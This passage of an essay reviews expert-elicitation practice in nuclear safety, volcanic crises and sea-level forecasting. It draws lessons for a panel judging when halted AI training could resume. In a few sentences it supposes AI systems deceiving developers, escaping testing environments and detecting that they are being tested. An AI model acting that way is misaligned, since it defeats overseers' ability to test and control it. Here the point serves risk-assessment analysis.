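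Forecasting tournaments offer some indirect support for performance weights. The Good Judgment Project selected a small group of "superforecasters" by their record, which in effect gave zero weight to about 98% of its participants, and it won the IARPA tournament. But the superforecasters were mostly ordinary citizens, and the questions they answered after being selected were of the same type as before, about current events. Someone who is good at predicting elections may have no special insight into whether an AI system will deceive its developers.

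Cooke and Goossens accept that it may be impossible to find seed questions that people consider relevant. In that case, they advise the analyst to give up on rational consensus and settle for a census or a political consensus. A panel on AI catastrophe might then have to weight its experts equally, and governments would have to choose between the mean and the median of their answers. In the five-expert example, the mean keeps the halt in place, while the median ends it.

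## The record in nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, relies partly on expert probabilities because the accidents it most wants to prevent are too rare to estimate from past frequency. It has already faced a choice between the mean and the median. In the late 1980s, two expert studies of earthquake hazard at the same power plants gave fairly similar medians but very different means, and it took years to find out why.

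The first large attempt in nuclear safety was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. His team traced how a fault such as a broken pipe could lead to a melted core, depending on which safety systems worked, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. Operating records didn't cover all of these probabilities, so the team also collected failure rates from experts and published reports. The sources disagreed widely. For the rupture of a section of high-quality steel pipe, the highest rate was more than 10,000 times the lowest. The team documented its inputs and gave them ranges, so others could at least see the disagreement.

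Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the general approach but concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. It objected, among other things, to how the team treated components that might fail together. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. Both fail once in a million attempts if the failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if a single cause always disables both. In some such cases, the team used the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about 1 in 32,000, with little evidence that this value was correct.

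In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of core melts, so the accident supported its account of how reactors fail. A single accident was much weaker evidence about whether the team had correctly estimated the probability of a core melt.

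### Panels and written reasons in NUREG-1150

The NRC's next major assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Reviewers of a 1987 draft complained that it relied on too few experts and that they could not trace the reasoning behind the estimates. The NRC's contractors rebuilt the procedure for the final version of 1990, in which about 40 experts gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions on some 50 issues. The experts first practised stating probabilities and learned about common errors such as overconfidence. They then had time to study the issues and run their own calculations before meeting to compare evidence. After the meeting, each expert gave their estimates separately, in an interview with a specialist in elicitation and a specialist in the subject. The analysts recorded each expert's reasons and averaged the distributions with equal weights.

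Experts disagreed about whether molten fuel would burn through the steel shell of the containment at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Some thought this almost certain and others almost impossible, so the average fell in a middle range that few of them believed. Readers could see the split because the individual answers were on record. Later research suggested that the outcome depends mainly on whether water covers the containment floor. If an AI panel split like this, it might do better to ask for an experiment that could resolve the disagreement than to report an average.

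The NRC used the results to compare the plants with its safety goals, set research priorities and review companies' assessments of their own plants. The procedure was well documented, but it did not weight experts by their answers to seed questions, so nobody knew how well calibrated the panels were.

### Two studies of the same sites

In 1886, an earthquake badly damaged Charleston, South Carolina. In 1982, the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess how likely large earthquakes were elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to assess the earthquake risk for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the industry run its own study, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did.

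| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Plant sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes happen | 11 individual experts | Six teams of experts |
| How strongly the ground shakes | Five individual experts | Three models, weighted by the analysts |

Both groups estimated the annual probability that shaking at a site would exceed a given strength. According to a review by the National Research Council, the two groups ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher than EPRI's, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians were generally within a factor of two of each other, although Livermore's was well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the reviewers plotted.

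In 1987, researchers at Livermore traced the gap to different models of ground shaking, different minimum earthquake sizes, and a correction for local soil that only Livermore applied. These differences did not explain why competent people with much the same data had chosen such different inputs.

Part of the answer is that a wider range raises the mean even if the best estimate stays the same. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which runs nuclear sites of its own, compared the two studies. Livermore's hazard probabilities, DOE (1992) noted, were close to a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. For that distribution,

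mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If the 90% range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If it runs from a hundredth to a hundred times, the mean is 50 times the median. Experts who become less sure in this way raise the mean about 19-fold without changing their best estimate.

Livermore had accidentally encouraged wide ranges by asking an awkward question. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes happen with the formula

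log₁₀ N = a − bm,

where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m. In the 1980s, Livermore asked its experts to fill in questionnaires giving a, b and the uncertainty in each. Suppose a is 3 and b could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. The highest and lowest rates then differ by a factor of 40 at magnitude 4 but by a factor of 630 at magnitude 7. In reality, a line with a steeper slope also needs a higher starting point to match the small earthquakes already on record. Treating a and b separately let in combinations that fitted no data, and the error was worst for the large earthquakes that matter most.

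Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993. This time, interviewers asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes, and showed the experts how their old answers compared with the historical record. Every expert's range narrowed substantially, mostly because of the better questioning, since their preferred values hardly changed. Together with new ground-shaking estimates, the narrower ranges lowered the mean probability of shaking above 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity) by a factor of 5 to 30.

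One of the five ground-shaking experts, known as expert 5, had also pushed up the means. As in the earlier five-expert example, a single very high estimate can dominate an equal-weighted average. But expert 5's estimates can account for only part of the gap, because revising the earthquake rates, which came from the other panel, reduced the means about fivefold by itself. Revising the inputs from all five ground-shaking experts reduced the means tenfold at some sites and not at all at others.

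DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) let sites with results from both studies start from the two medians, leaving out expert 5. This was a reasonable fix because the medians were more stable. But DOE chose to use medians and leave out expert 5 after seeing the results, and both choices tended to lower the estimated hazard. A pre-registered rule for outliers would stop a government from dropping its most worried AI expert in the same way.

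The revised Livermore results were much closer to EPRI's, but this did not show that the lower figures were right. At DOE's Savannah River site in South Carolina, newer studies estimated stronger shaking than the design values based on the two older ones. WSRC's *SRS Bedrock PSHA Design Basis Justification* (2005) attributes this mainly to a higher rate of Charleston earthquakes and better treatment of uncertainty. The NRC also found in 2010 that shaking beyond the design level was more likely at some eastern plants than it had thought. The next year it selected 27 reactors for priority review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011).

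### The SSHAC guidelines

In 1993, the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). They first wanted it to reconcile two conflicting seismic hazard studies, but its seven members decided that advice for future studies would be more useful. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that results differed mainly because of procedure rather than earth science. They defined four levels of study. A sponsor chooses among these based on how important and disputed an issue is and how much money is available.

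| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reviews the literature and estimates the range of expert views |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts specialists to question them about their models and data |
| 3 | The integrator brings the specialists together to debate, then makes the estimate |
| 4 | A panel of experts evaluates the evidence, and a facilitator combines their judgments |

In earlier studies, experts sometimes defended their own models when they were supposed to judge everyone's, so SSHAC separated the roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, and a resource expert supplies data or knowledge of a method. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any of their own. The integrator combines the evaluations into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. One person may take different roles at different stages, but everyone must know which role that person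 is playing.

SSHAC asked the evaluators first for their own estimates, and then for a distribution that represented the whole informed technical community. It did not expect them to agree on the science. In a trial workshop, the experts disagreed about which ground-shaking model they would choose if they could have only one, but they gave very similar weights when they could spread them over all the models. Experts might be able to reach this kind of consensus, though it is less demanding than what most people have in mind when they call for scientific agreement that AI is safe.

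The approach also gave integrators a way to deal with outliers. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. An integrator could reduce this expert's weight because hardly anyone else held that view and the expert had no data to support it. The lack of data is a much better reason than the lack of agreement, since a lone expert may have noticed something real. Later NRC guidance changed the aim from representing the community's views to representing the "technically defensible" interpretations, which emphasizes the evidence for a model more than how many experts support it.

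SSHAC also recommended participatory peer review, in which reviewers follow a study from the beginning instead of seeing only the final report, so they can correct a badly worded question before the experts answer it. But reviewers who help shape a study become less independent of it. The National Research Council's panel faced this problem when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked it to comment on SSHAC's work in progress, and the panel agreed only to "arms-length" interaction.

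The NRC still uses the SSHAC process. Its regulations require applicants to address the uncertainty in their earthquake estimates, and its 2012 guidance, revised in 2018, explains how to run the more demanding studies. DOE, EPRI and the NRC stopped producing rival regional models and sponsored a joint one, *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*. Power Magazine reported that the NRC expected it to give higher probabilities of strong shaking than earlier models. The industry thus accepted a shared model that was likely to make its plants look less safe, which is some evidence that the process can produce results that people accept even against their own interests.

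### Combining answers by formula

The NRC used a different approach in a series of studies with the European Commission in the 1990s. Expert panels estimated how radioactive material released from a reactor spreads in a plume, how much of it settles on crops and soil, and how it affects people's health. The study of material sinking through soil, described earlier, was part of this series. Analysts used a fixed formula to combine the experts' distributions, and no integrator had to judge what the wider community believed.

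They also had seed questions for many of the topics, such as measurements from experiments in which researchers released tracer gas. This allowed them to calculate performance weights, but the main results used equal weights. Cooke and Goossens explain that the aim was political rather than rational consensus. Two governments that distrust each other might also prefer equal weights for AI, even if the seed questions showed that some of their experts were much better calibrated than others.

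The formula is easier to audit because an outsider can redo the calculation. SSHAC also prefers numerical weights, but it lets integrators weigh the evidence less formally when fixed weights seem artificial. A second integrator could then reach a different result from the same answers, and an auditor could read the first integrator's reasons but not replicate the judgment.

Discussion and feedback expose faulty questions better than performance weights do. Performance weights could not have fixed Livermore's original study, because all 11 earthquake experts had answered the same badly designed question. A panel on AI risk could use both approaches by holding open discussions with reviewers present while the experts examine the evidence, then combining their answers with a fixed formula.

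### Yucca Mountain and the one-in-100-million threshold

In the 1990s, the US Department of Energy (DOE) needed to know whether its safety case for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had to cover a volcanic eruption through the waste. Small volcanoes had erupted nearby, the latest roughly 80,000 years ago. Federal rules let DOE leave out events with less than about a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring each year.

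DOE convened ten experts and weighted them equally. In 1996, their combined distribution had a mean of 1.5 in 100 million per year, just above the threshold. Its 90% range ran from about one-twentieth of the threshold to five times the threshold. DOE therefore kept volcanic events in the analysis, and its 2008 licence application showed them among the largest contributors to the long-term radiation dose. A second panel finished that year, and its mean was about twice as high, so the decision would have been the same.

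NRC staff accepted DOE's analysis of the repository's long-term safety in 2014, but the government had already stopped funding the project, and the repository has no licence. The elicitation was useful because the rules already specified what to do on either side of the threshold. The panel also had the modest job of deciding whether DOE must analyse a danger further, and a mistake on the cautious side would only have created some extra work. A panel that wrongly cleared AI training to resume could do far more harm.

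A threshold can also become outdated when the estimates behind it change. In the 1990s, the NRC estimated the yearly chance of shaking beyond the design level at 29 eastern plant sites, and the typical figure was 1 in 100,000. It told builders of new plants to design for shaking that rare. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that by 2004, new models had raised the figure for the same sites to 6 or 7 in 100,000. The NRC could keep the old number and hold new plants to a stricter standard than existing ones, or update it and accept a higher estimated risk. If governments define tolerable AI risk by comparison with existing systems, they should decide beforehand what happens to the threshold when experts revise their estimates for those systems.

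### Checks against events

Researchers have checked few of these estimates against what happened. US commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and had one partial core melt. If the Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year applied to all of them, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one melt, so the record is compatible with the estimate, but also with a rate several times higher. Rasmussen's team studied only two reactors in detail, and other plants may carry different risks.

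Earthquake estimates for a single site are even harder to test, since the relevant shaking might come once in 100,000 years. Mak and Schorlemmer, in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, tested a different set of hazard estimates against recorded shaking by combining sites across whole regions. They explain that a meaningful comparison needs a large dataset. Pooling sites can show whether a model is wrong on average, but it may miss errors at individual sites that cancel each other out.

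In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its designers had planned for. Between 1994 and 2011, the 69 sites in the Livermore study accumulated roughly 1,200 site-years. The chance of at least one such case in that time was about 1% if each site had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, and about 7% with the revised figure of 6 or 7 in 100,000. This suggests that the older figure was too low, but one earthquake is weak evidence, and the chance actually varied between sites.

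The absence of an event can sometimes help check expert estimates. An expert study of ground shaking at Yucca Mountain gave values for the rarest earthquakes so extreme that many seismologists considered them physically impossible. The rock there is nearly 13 million years old and lacks the damage that such shaking would have caused, so the US Department of Energy lowered the most extreme estimates. Frontier AI has no comparable record. A few years without a catastrophe can rule out only high annual probabilities, and each new generation of systems may carry different risks.

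North Anna's two reactors stayed shut for nearly three months after an earthquake. The NRC allowed them to restart in November 2011, after inspections found only minor damage. Inspectors could examine the pipes and pumps directly, so the NRC did not need experts to agree on how often such earthquakes happen.

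## The record at volcanoes, including decisions to let people return

Officials who evacuate land around a volcano have to rely on estimates of when people can safely use it again, because nobody can inspect a magma chamber the way inspectors examined the pipes at North Anna. Scientists on Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, have made such estimates repeatedly since 1997, and their work is probably the closest precedent for judging when to resume AI training. The island's Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years. The eruption destroyed the main town, Plymouth, and by 2014 the population had fallen from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

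The main danger is a pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot gas, ash and rock that kills almost everyone in its path. On Montserrat, most flows start with the collapse of part of the lava dome, a mound of thick lava over the vent.

### The December 1997 assessment

Scientists on Montserrat adopted Cooke's classical model in the first weeks of the crisis, which was its first use in a volcanic emergency. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) drew on a March 1997 elicitation of five scientists in Britain and ten observatory staff. Three months later, a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. Officials had already closed the zone, so a better probability estimate might not have saved the victims.

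In December 1997, the British government asked for a scientific assessment followed by a separate analysis of the risk to people. The volcanologists broke each large question into parts that were easier to estimate and debated the evidence on each. They then answered individually, without having to agree, and an analyst weighted the answers by each person's score on seed questions. If the answers differed widely, the group checked whether someone had misunderstood the question, discussed it again and, if there was time, repeated the elicitation.

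One question was how much longer the eruption would last. The group knew that 167 historical eruptions of the same type had lasted five years on average, and that eruptions at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four. At its current rate, the volcano would need about three more years to match the volume of its prehistoric eruptions. But lava kept returning until February 2010, more than 14 years after the eruption began. The comparisons were reasonable, but an average of five years can include a few eruptions that last decades.

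The hardest question concerned an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far. Nothing of that size had ever happened on Montserrat. The world's roughly 1,500 volcanoes together produce one such eruption every 25 years, or one per 37,500 years for an average volcano. Many of the scientists thought this volcano was too small and had the wrong kind of magma, but they would not rule it out, because any volcano's first very large eruption has no precedent there. A panel on AI catastrophe would also have to judge an unprecedented event, but it would have no comparable set of cases from which to calculate a base rate.

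The analysts arranged the probabilities in an event tree, a diagram of what may happen next, and multiplied them along each path, as Rasmussen's team had done for reactors. Suppose, for illustration, that a large dome collapse has a 30% chance of happening in the coming year, that the flow then has a 20% chance of heading north-west, and that a flow in that direction has a 5% chance of reaching a particular village. The annual risk to someone who is always in the village is 3 in 1,000. Anyone who thinks this is too high can identify which of the three estimates they disagree with.

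Because each number is uncertain, the analysts used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the coming period thousands of times, each time drawing the probabilities from the experts' ranges and counting the deaths. The share of runs with at least ten deaths, for example, gives the probability that at least ten people will die. The analysts plotted these probabilities for different numbers of deaths and calculated each person's annual risk of dying.

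They reported the risk on a scale devised by England's chief medical officer (Sparks, 2009). It runs from "negligible", for an annual risk below 1 in a million, through "minimal", up to 1 in 100,000, to "high", above 1 in 100. They also compared the volcanic risk with the risks from hurricanes and earthquakes. A chart from September 2001 in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) shows all three, along with how much the volcanic risk would fall if officials enlarged the exclusion zone. Officials could therefore see what an evacuation would achieve before ordering it.

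### A stable method with changing inputs

The Risk Assessment Panel formed in December 1997 met about every six months, and a Scientific Advisory Committee replaced it in 2003. Aspinall and Wadge (2015) explain in *Risk assessment case history* that the scientists kept the same method so that officials could compare one assessment with the next. If the method changed, the estimated risk might jump even though the volcano's activity had not changed. At each meeting, the committee typically estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios over the next year. The estimates were valid only until the next significant event, after which the committee had to update them.

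The seed questions also stayed the same. They were drawn up hastily in the first weeks of the crisis, and more than 70 scientists and support staff eventually answered them. One was about the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows, and another was about the cost of a well-known evacuation. Such questions test judgment about volcanic hazards in general, but it is less clear how well they predict skill at forecasting this volcano.

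With the standard scoring formula, the best-scoring person would have received 48,000 times the weight of the worst. An analyst can reduce this ratio by scoring people as if they had answered fewer seed questions. With half the actual number of questions, the ratio fell to 174, and with a third it fell to 27. Aspinall writes that people who commission an elicitation often find the smaller ratios easier to accept. Smaller ratios also widen the combined ranges, because poorly scoring experts with extreme answers have more influence.

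The method included the local technicians, who faced the eruption daily but whose views a traditional hierarchy would probably have ignored. Because their answers were semi-confidential, they could disagree with senior colleagues without doing so in front of politicians or journalists.

The committee could not keep everything constant. In January 2007, part of the dome collapsed and sent flows down the Belham Valley, near inhabited areas. By late March, the committee was using four computer models of pyroclastic flows instead of one, and sideways blasts were covered for the first time. Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, found that the calculated risk rose because of the new models, not because of any change in the volcano. The scientists regarded the increase as real, since they now understood a danger they had previously left out. They were probably right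 to include that danger, but a stable method was supposed to prevent this kind of jump.

### Who decided where people could go

The committee only advises. Under a 1996 law, the Governor, whom Britain appoints, could order evacuations in consultation with a local committee of officials. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory gave day-to-day advice and recommended changes to the hazard level. Its *Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (2008) shows how a table written in advance linked five hazard levels to restrictions on access. The lowest level typically meant more than a year with no measured activity.

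Aspinall and Wadge report that neither Montserrat nor anywhere else had set a tolerable level of volcanic risk. Officials also gave the committee no formal account of why they moved a boundary. Most of their decisions were consistent with the estimated risks, but few if any can be traced directly to the committee's advice. An outsider can therefore check how the scientists reached a probability, but not how officials went from there to a decision.

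After the 2007 collapse, the committee warned in February that the existing evacuation boundary had no margin of safety, and the local committee evacuated an additional area. Some residents thought this unnecessary. One complained to Donovan and Oppenheimer that one house had to be evacuated while the house next door did not. A group of residents had taken the Governor to court during an earlier evacuation, which lasted from October 2002 to July 2003.

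The boundary also affected the risk estimates. The committee calculated an average risk for everyone in a zone, and it pointed out in its February report that the risk per person would be higher if the boundary enclosed a smaller area near the valley. For example, if a zone contains 100 people who each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 900 who each face 1 in 100,000, the average is about 1 in 9,200, but the first group's risk is about nine times that. AI developers could similarly make a dangerous system look safer by averaging its risk with that of many harmless ones, so a panel should define the group of systems before it estimates their risk.

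### Declaring the eruption over

The committee looks for three signs that magma is still active:

- swarms of low-frequency earthquakes, or continuous tremor;
- more than 50 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a day;
- ground movement caused by pressure deep below the volcano.

Any one of these signs is enough to stop the committee from declaring the eruption over. In September 2009, Discover Magazine's *Monday Musings* reported, the committee suggested that the eruption might be ending. Earthquakes had become rarer, and there had been no dome growth or explosions for six months. But gas emissions had stayed roughly constant for 18 months, so the volcano did not meet the criteria. *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, by Wadge, Voight and colleagues, dates the return of flowing lava to that October. The committee's informal impression had been too optimistic, and the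 gas criterion kept it from declaring the eruption over too early.

Because of the same caution, the eruption is still officially ongoing after more than 15 years without new lava. Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* reports that sulphur dioxide still averaged about 300 tonnes a day in November 2025, six times the limit. Low-frequency earthquakes had been more common since 2024, and the ground was still swelling, though more slowly. If Montserrat had required the eruption to end before anyone could use the closed land, people might have had to wait decades.

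A volcano may remain dangerous after an eruption ends. In July 1998, about four months after lava stopped flowing, heavy rain brought down a fifth of the dome. Old domes elsewhere have collapsed long after their volcanoes stopped erupting. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment for an Eruption Hiatus, or Post-eruption Unrest Context* (2020) therefore estimates the remaining risk of a collapse without first deciding whether the eruption is over.

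A long silence is hard to interpret because the eruption may have ended or may still produce flows, but rarely. The researchers assume that flows occur at some average rate until the eruption ends at an unknown time, and they estimate that time from the histories of hundreds of similar volcanoes. They don't know the rate, so they look for the one that gives the highest probability of another flow.

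In a simplified version, suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the eruption has ended, and seven years then pass without a flow. If a continuing eruption produced an average of one flow a year, seven quiet years would be very unlikely, so the eruption has almost certainly ended, and the chance of a flow in the next five years is only about 0.1%. If it produced one a century, seven quiet years would be only weak evidence that it had ended, but flows would be so rare that the chance is still only 2.4%. The chance is highest, at 14%, when the rate is about one flow every seven years, so officials can plan for 14% without knowing the true rate.

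A panel on AI could use the same reasoning after several quiet years, but the ceiling depends heavily on the initial 50%. Volcanologists can base that figure on other eruptions, whereas AI experts would have to rely on judgment.

### Reopening parts of Zone V

The committee now treats some parts of Zone V, the closed southern part of the island, as more dangerous than others. Five people, including the observatory's director, attended its November 2024 meeting, according to ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee meets in Montserrat for their 29th Review* (2024). According to Discover Montserrat's summary, *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest*, the committee's report estimated that the volcano posed an annual risk of death of less than 3 in a million to someone working in Zone V under the current access rules. This is similar to the risk from hurricanes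 or regional earthquakes.

ZJB Radio's *Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) Report Highlights Possibility of Controlled Access* describes the advice that followed in early 2025:

1. Identify areas where the volcanic risk is low and comparable to that from other natural hazards in the region, then consider economic and other needs.
2. Keep the most dangerous areas closed, including the surroundings of the dome and the Tar River.
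3. Assess particular sites separately if someone has a reason to use them.

The government was considering access for sand mining, tourism and research, and would make the final decision. The local committee of officials planned to discuss the advice that February. The scientific committee's November 2025 statement doesn't mention any change in access. In it, the committee said steam explosions could occur without warning but would probably affect only the volcano's upper slopes. It said larger flows and explosions that could reach the lower slopes were highly unlikely without warning signs.

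The estimate of 3 in a million depends on how people currently use the zone. A miner who worked there ten times as many hours as today's typical worker would face roughly ten times the risk. The scientists also proposed how much risk was acceptable, which is a political judgment, when they chose other natural hazards as the benchmark. The government might reasonably choose a different standard for mining, because it can decide whether to allow mining, while residents cannot avoid hurricanes without leaving the island.

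For AI, the advice suggests that governments could permit a specific kind of training run under specific safeguards while keeping others prohibited, instead of raising a single training limit step by step. They would not need a panel to declare AI in general safe. The analogy is weaker for AI systems that people can copy, because copies can spread while a lava dome stays inside Zone V.

### How well the forecasts did

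Most of the committee's forecasts covered only the next year, so it could check them. A typical forecast was the probability that the next significant development within a year would be the return of lava. In one case, the experts' combined estimate was 34%, with a range of 6% to 66%.

Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports how 110 such forecasts performed. He used the Brier skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline. It is

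skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast)/(Brier score of the baseline),

where the Brier score is the squared error of the stated probability, or half the value used in the IARPA tournament. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

| Forecasts | Number | Positive skill | Zero or negative skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 84 (76%) | 26 (24%) |
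| About threats to life | 75 | 61 (81%) | 14 (19%) |
| Others | 35 | 23 (66%) | 12 (34%) |

(The published figure for threats to life is 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%.) In some of the failures, the experts had given too high a probability to a life-threatening scenario, which Aspinall interprets as caution. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they had considered, and that the volcano had killed nobody since June 1997.

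This record is much better than that of most elicitations, but the percentages may make it look more impressive than it is. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline as "uninformed". If that means giving every event a 50% chance, a forecaster can earn a positive score just by being on the right side of 50%. The forecast of 34% would have a skill of 0.53 if lava didn't return. Someone who gave every large explosion a 2% chance would nearly always score well, because large explosions are rare. A more demanding baseline would be how often each event had happened in earlier years.

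Counting positive scores also ignores how large the successes and failures were. The committee usually met every six months but forecast a year ahead, so some forecasts probably overlapped, and a single quiet year could count as a success more than once. The scientists who evaluated the forecasts had also helped make them.

Even so, frequent feedback probably helped. If the committee overestimated a danger, it could find out within a year and adjust its next forecast. The observatory also continuously measured earthquakes, gas and ground movement, which reflect physical processes that volcanologists partly understand. Feedback helps most with events that happen often. Good forecasts of ordinary dome collapses, however many there are, can't show that the experts were right about an explosion 100 times larger.

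A panel on AI could make year-ahead forecasts of observable events, such as systems escaping their testing environments. Its task would be harder than the Montserrat committee's, partly because some systems may detect that they are being tested.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

Aspinall traces the idea of using structured elicitation at volcanoes to a 1976 crisis on the French island of Guadeloupe. The volcano La Soufrière shook and threw out steam and ash, and officials evacuated more than 70,000 people for several months. Two prominent French scientists quarrelled in public. Claude Allègre feared a deadly eruption, while Haroun Tazieff insisted that the explosions were only steam. They disagreed partly about whether the ash contained fresh volcanic glass, which would suggest that new magma was rising.

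That November, an international committee under the American geophysicist Frank Press concluded that a dangerous eruption was unlikely, and officials began to let people return. The magma never reached the surface. Other scientists and the public then criticised the volcanologists severely, and the field lost credibility.

In November 2007, seven experts met in Bristol to assess the value of the evidence from the 1976 crisis at La Soufrière in Guadeloupe. *A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis* records their answers to 62 questions. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) combines evidence from the crisis in a Bayesian belief network, a set of linked probabilities that an analyst updates as observations arrive.

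The answers show that some of the warning signs could resolve little of the uncertainty. Given unrest deep below the volcano, the experts' median probability that magma was rising was 10%. The table shows their median probabilities of two observations and how each alone would change that 10%.

| Observation | Probability if magma is not rising | Probability if magma is rising | Updated chance that magma is rising |
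|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide in the gas | 50% | 69% | 13% |
| Fresh glass in the ash | 16% | 79% | 35% |

Detecting sulphur dioxide hardly changes the estimated probability that magma is rising, though this may partly reflect the experts' ignorance. Four of the seven gave exactly 50% as the probability of detecting the gas when magma was not rising, and the facilitator noted that the issue needed more discussion.

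Fresh glass was more informative, but the experts were extremely unsure how often it would turn up when no magma was rising. Their combined 90% range ran from 0.0035% to 49%. Finding glass would make rising magma almost certain at the lower end but only 15% likely at the upper end, so two careful scientists could reach opposite conclusions from the same ash.

An elicitation in 1976 probably wouldn't have ended the quarrel, but it could have shown officials that much of it depended on one question about glass. They could then have sent samples to several laboratories. The 2007 experts knew that no magmatic eruption had followed, which may have made the warning signs seem weaker to them than they would have in 1976.

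### Whakaari/White Island

New Zealand's GNS Science, which monitors the island volcano Whakaari, went further than Montserrat by comparing elicited probabilities with fixed limits. Its volcanologists estimated the chance of an eruption in the coming weeks, and GNS used the estimate to calculate the hourly risk of death for an employee near the vent. Higher risks required approval from more senior managers, and staff could not go if the risk exceeded a set limit.

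Suppose the experts put the chance of an eruption in the next four weeks at 10%, and an eruption would kill half the people near the vent. Each hour near the vent then carries about a 1 in 13,000 risk of death. That may be tolerable for a scientist who collects a gas sample once, but a guide who worked there 200 hours a year at the same risk would have about a 1.5% annual chance of dying.

The limits applied only to GNS staff. Tour companies made their own decisions and kept taking visitors to the island after GNS raised the alert level in November 2019. On 9 December, the volcano erupted while 47 people were there, and 22 of them died. GNS later pleaded guilty to a safety charge concerning the helicopter pilots it had hired to take its staff to the island. If a panel's decision on AI training bound only the companies that had agreed to it, other developers could keep training, as the tour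 companies kept running tours.

Three days after the eruption, GNS put the chance of another one within 24 hours at 50% to 60%. The next day, a military team landed and recovered six bodies. If the risk was constant, the chance of an eruption during a four-hour visit was about 12%. The authorities accepted this risk, which would have been indefensible for a tour, to return the dead to their families.

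## The record in climate risk

The Montserrat committee could check most of its forecasts within a year, but engineers planning a flood barrier for 2100 have to commit money decades before they learn how high the sea will be. Their largest unknown is how fast the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica will lose ice. If all three melted completely, the sea would rise by about 65 metres. Computer models still poorly represent some of the processes that could speed up the loss, and satellites have tracked the ice sheets' total mass only since 1992.

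The upper estimate often matters more to engineers than the median, since a barrier built for the median rise has an even chance of being too low. Sea-level studies usually report the 95th percentile along with the median.

### The 2013 study

*An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) invited 26 leading experts to complete a questionnaire in 2010. Fourteen replied, and 13 of them answered again in 2012. They gave quantiles for how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100, based on their own expectations of future warming, which came to about 3.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Bamber and Aspinall weighted the experts' answers using Cooke's classical model. The combined estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise from 2010 to 2100 had a median of 29 cm and a 95% quantile of 84 cm.

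The weights came from only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall acknowledged that more would have been better. With four seeds, an expert whose 90% ranges miss two true values, one above the range and one below, still gets a calibration score of about 0.25. An expert who missed half of 16 seeds in the same way would score about 0.001.

### The dispute over the upper estimate

The experts had estimated yearly rates in 2100, but the headline figures were for the total rise over 90 years. To convert the rates into totals, the analysts fitted a curve to each ice sheet's three quantiles and made assumptions about how strongly the ice sheets' contributions were correlated. They also assumed that the yearly rate would grow linearly from 2010. *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise* (de Vries and van de Wal, 2015) reports that these choices strongly affected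 the upper estimate.

The curve was a shifted lognormal distribution:

Y = τ + e^X,

where X follows a bell curve and τ is the lowest value that Y can approach. If L, M and H are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the curve fits all three exactly when

(M − τ)² = (L − τ)(H − τ).

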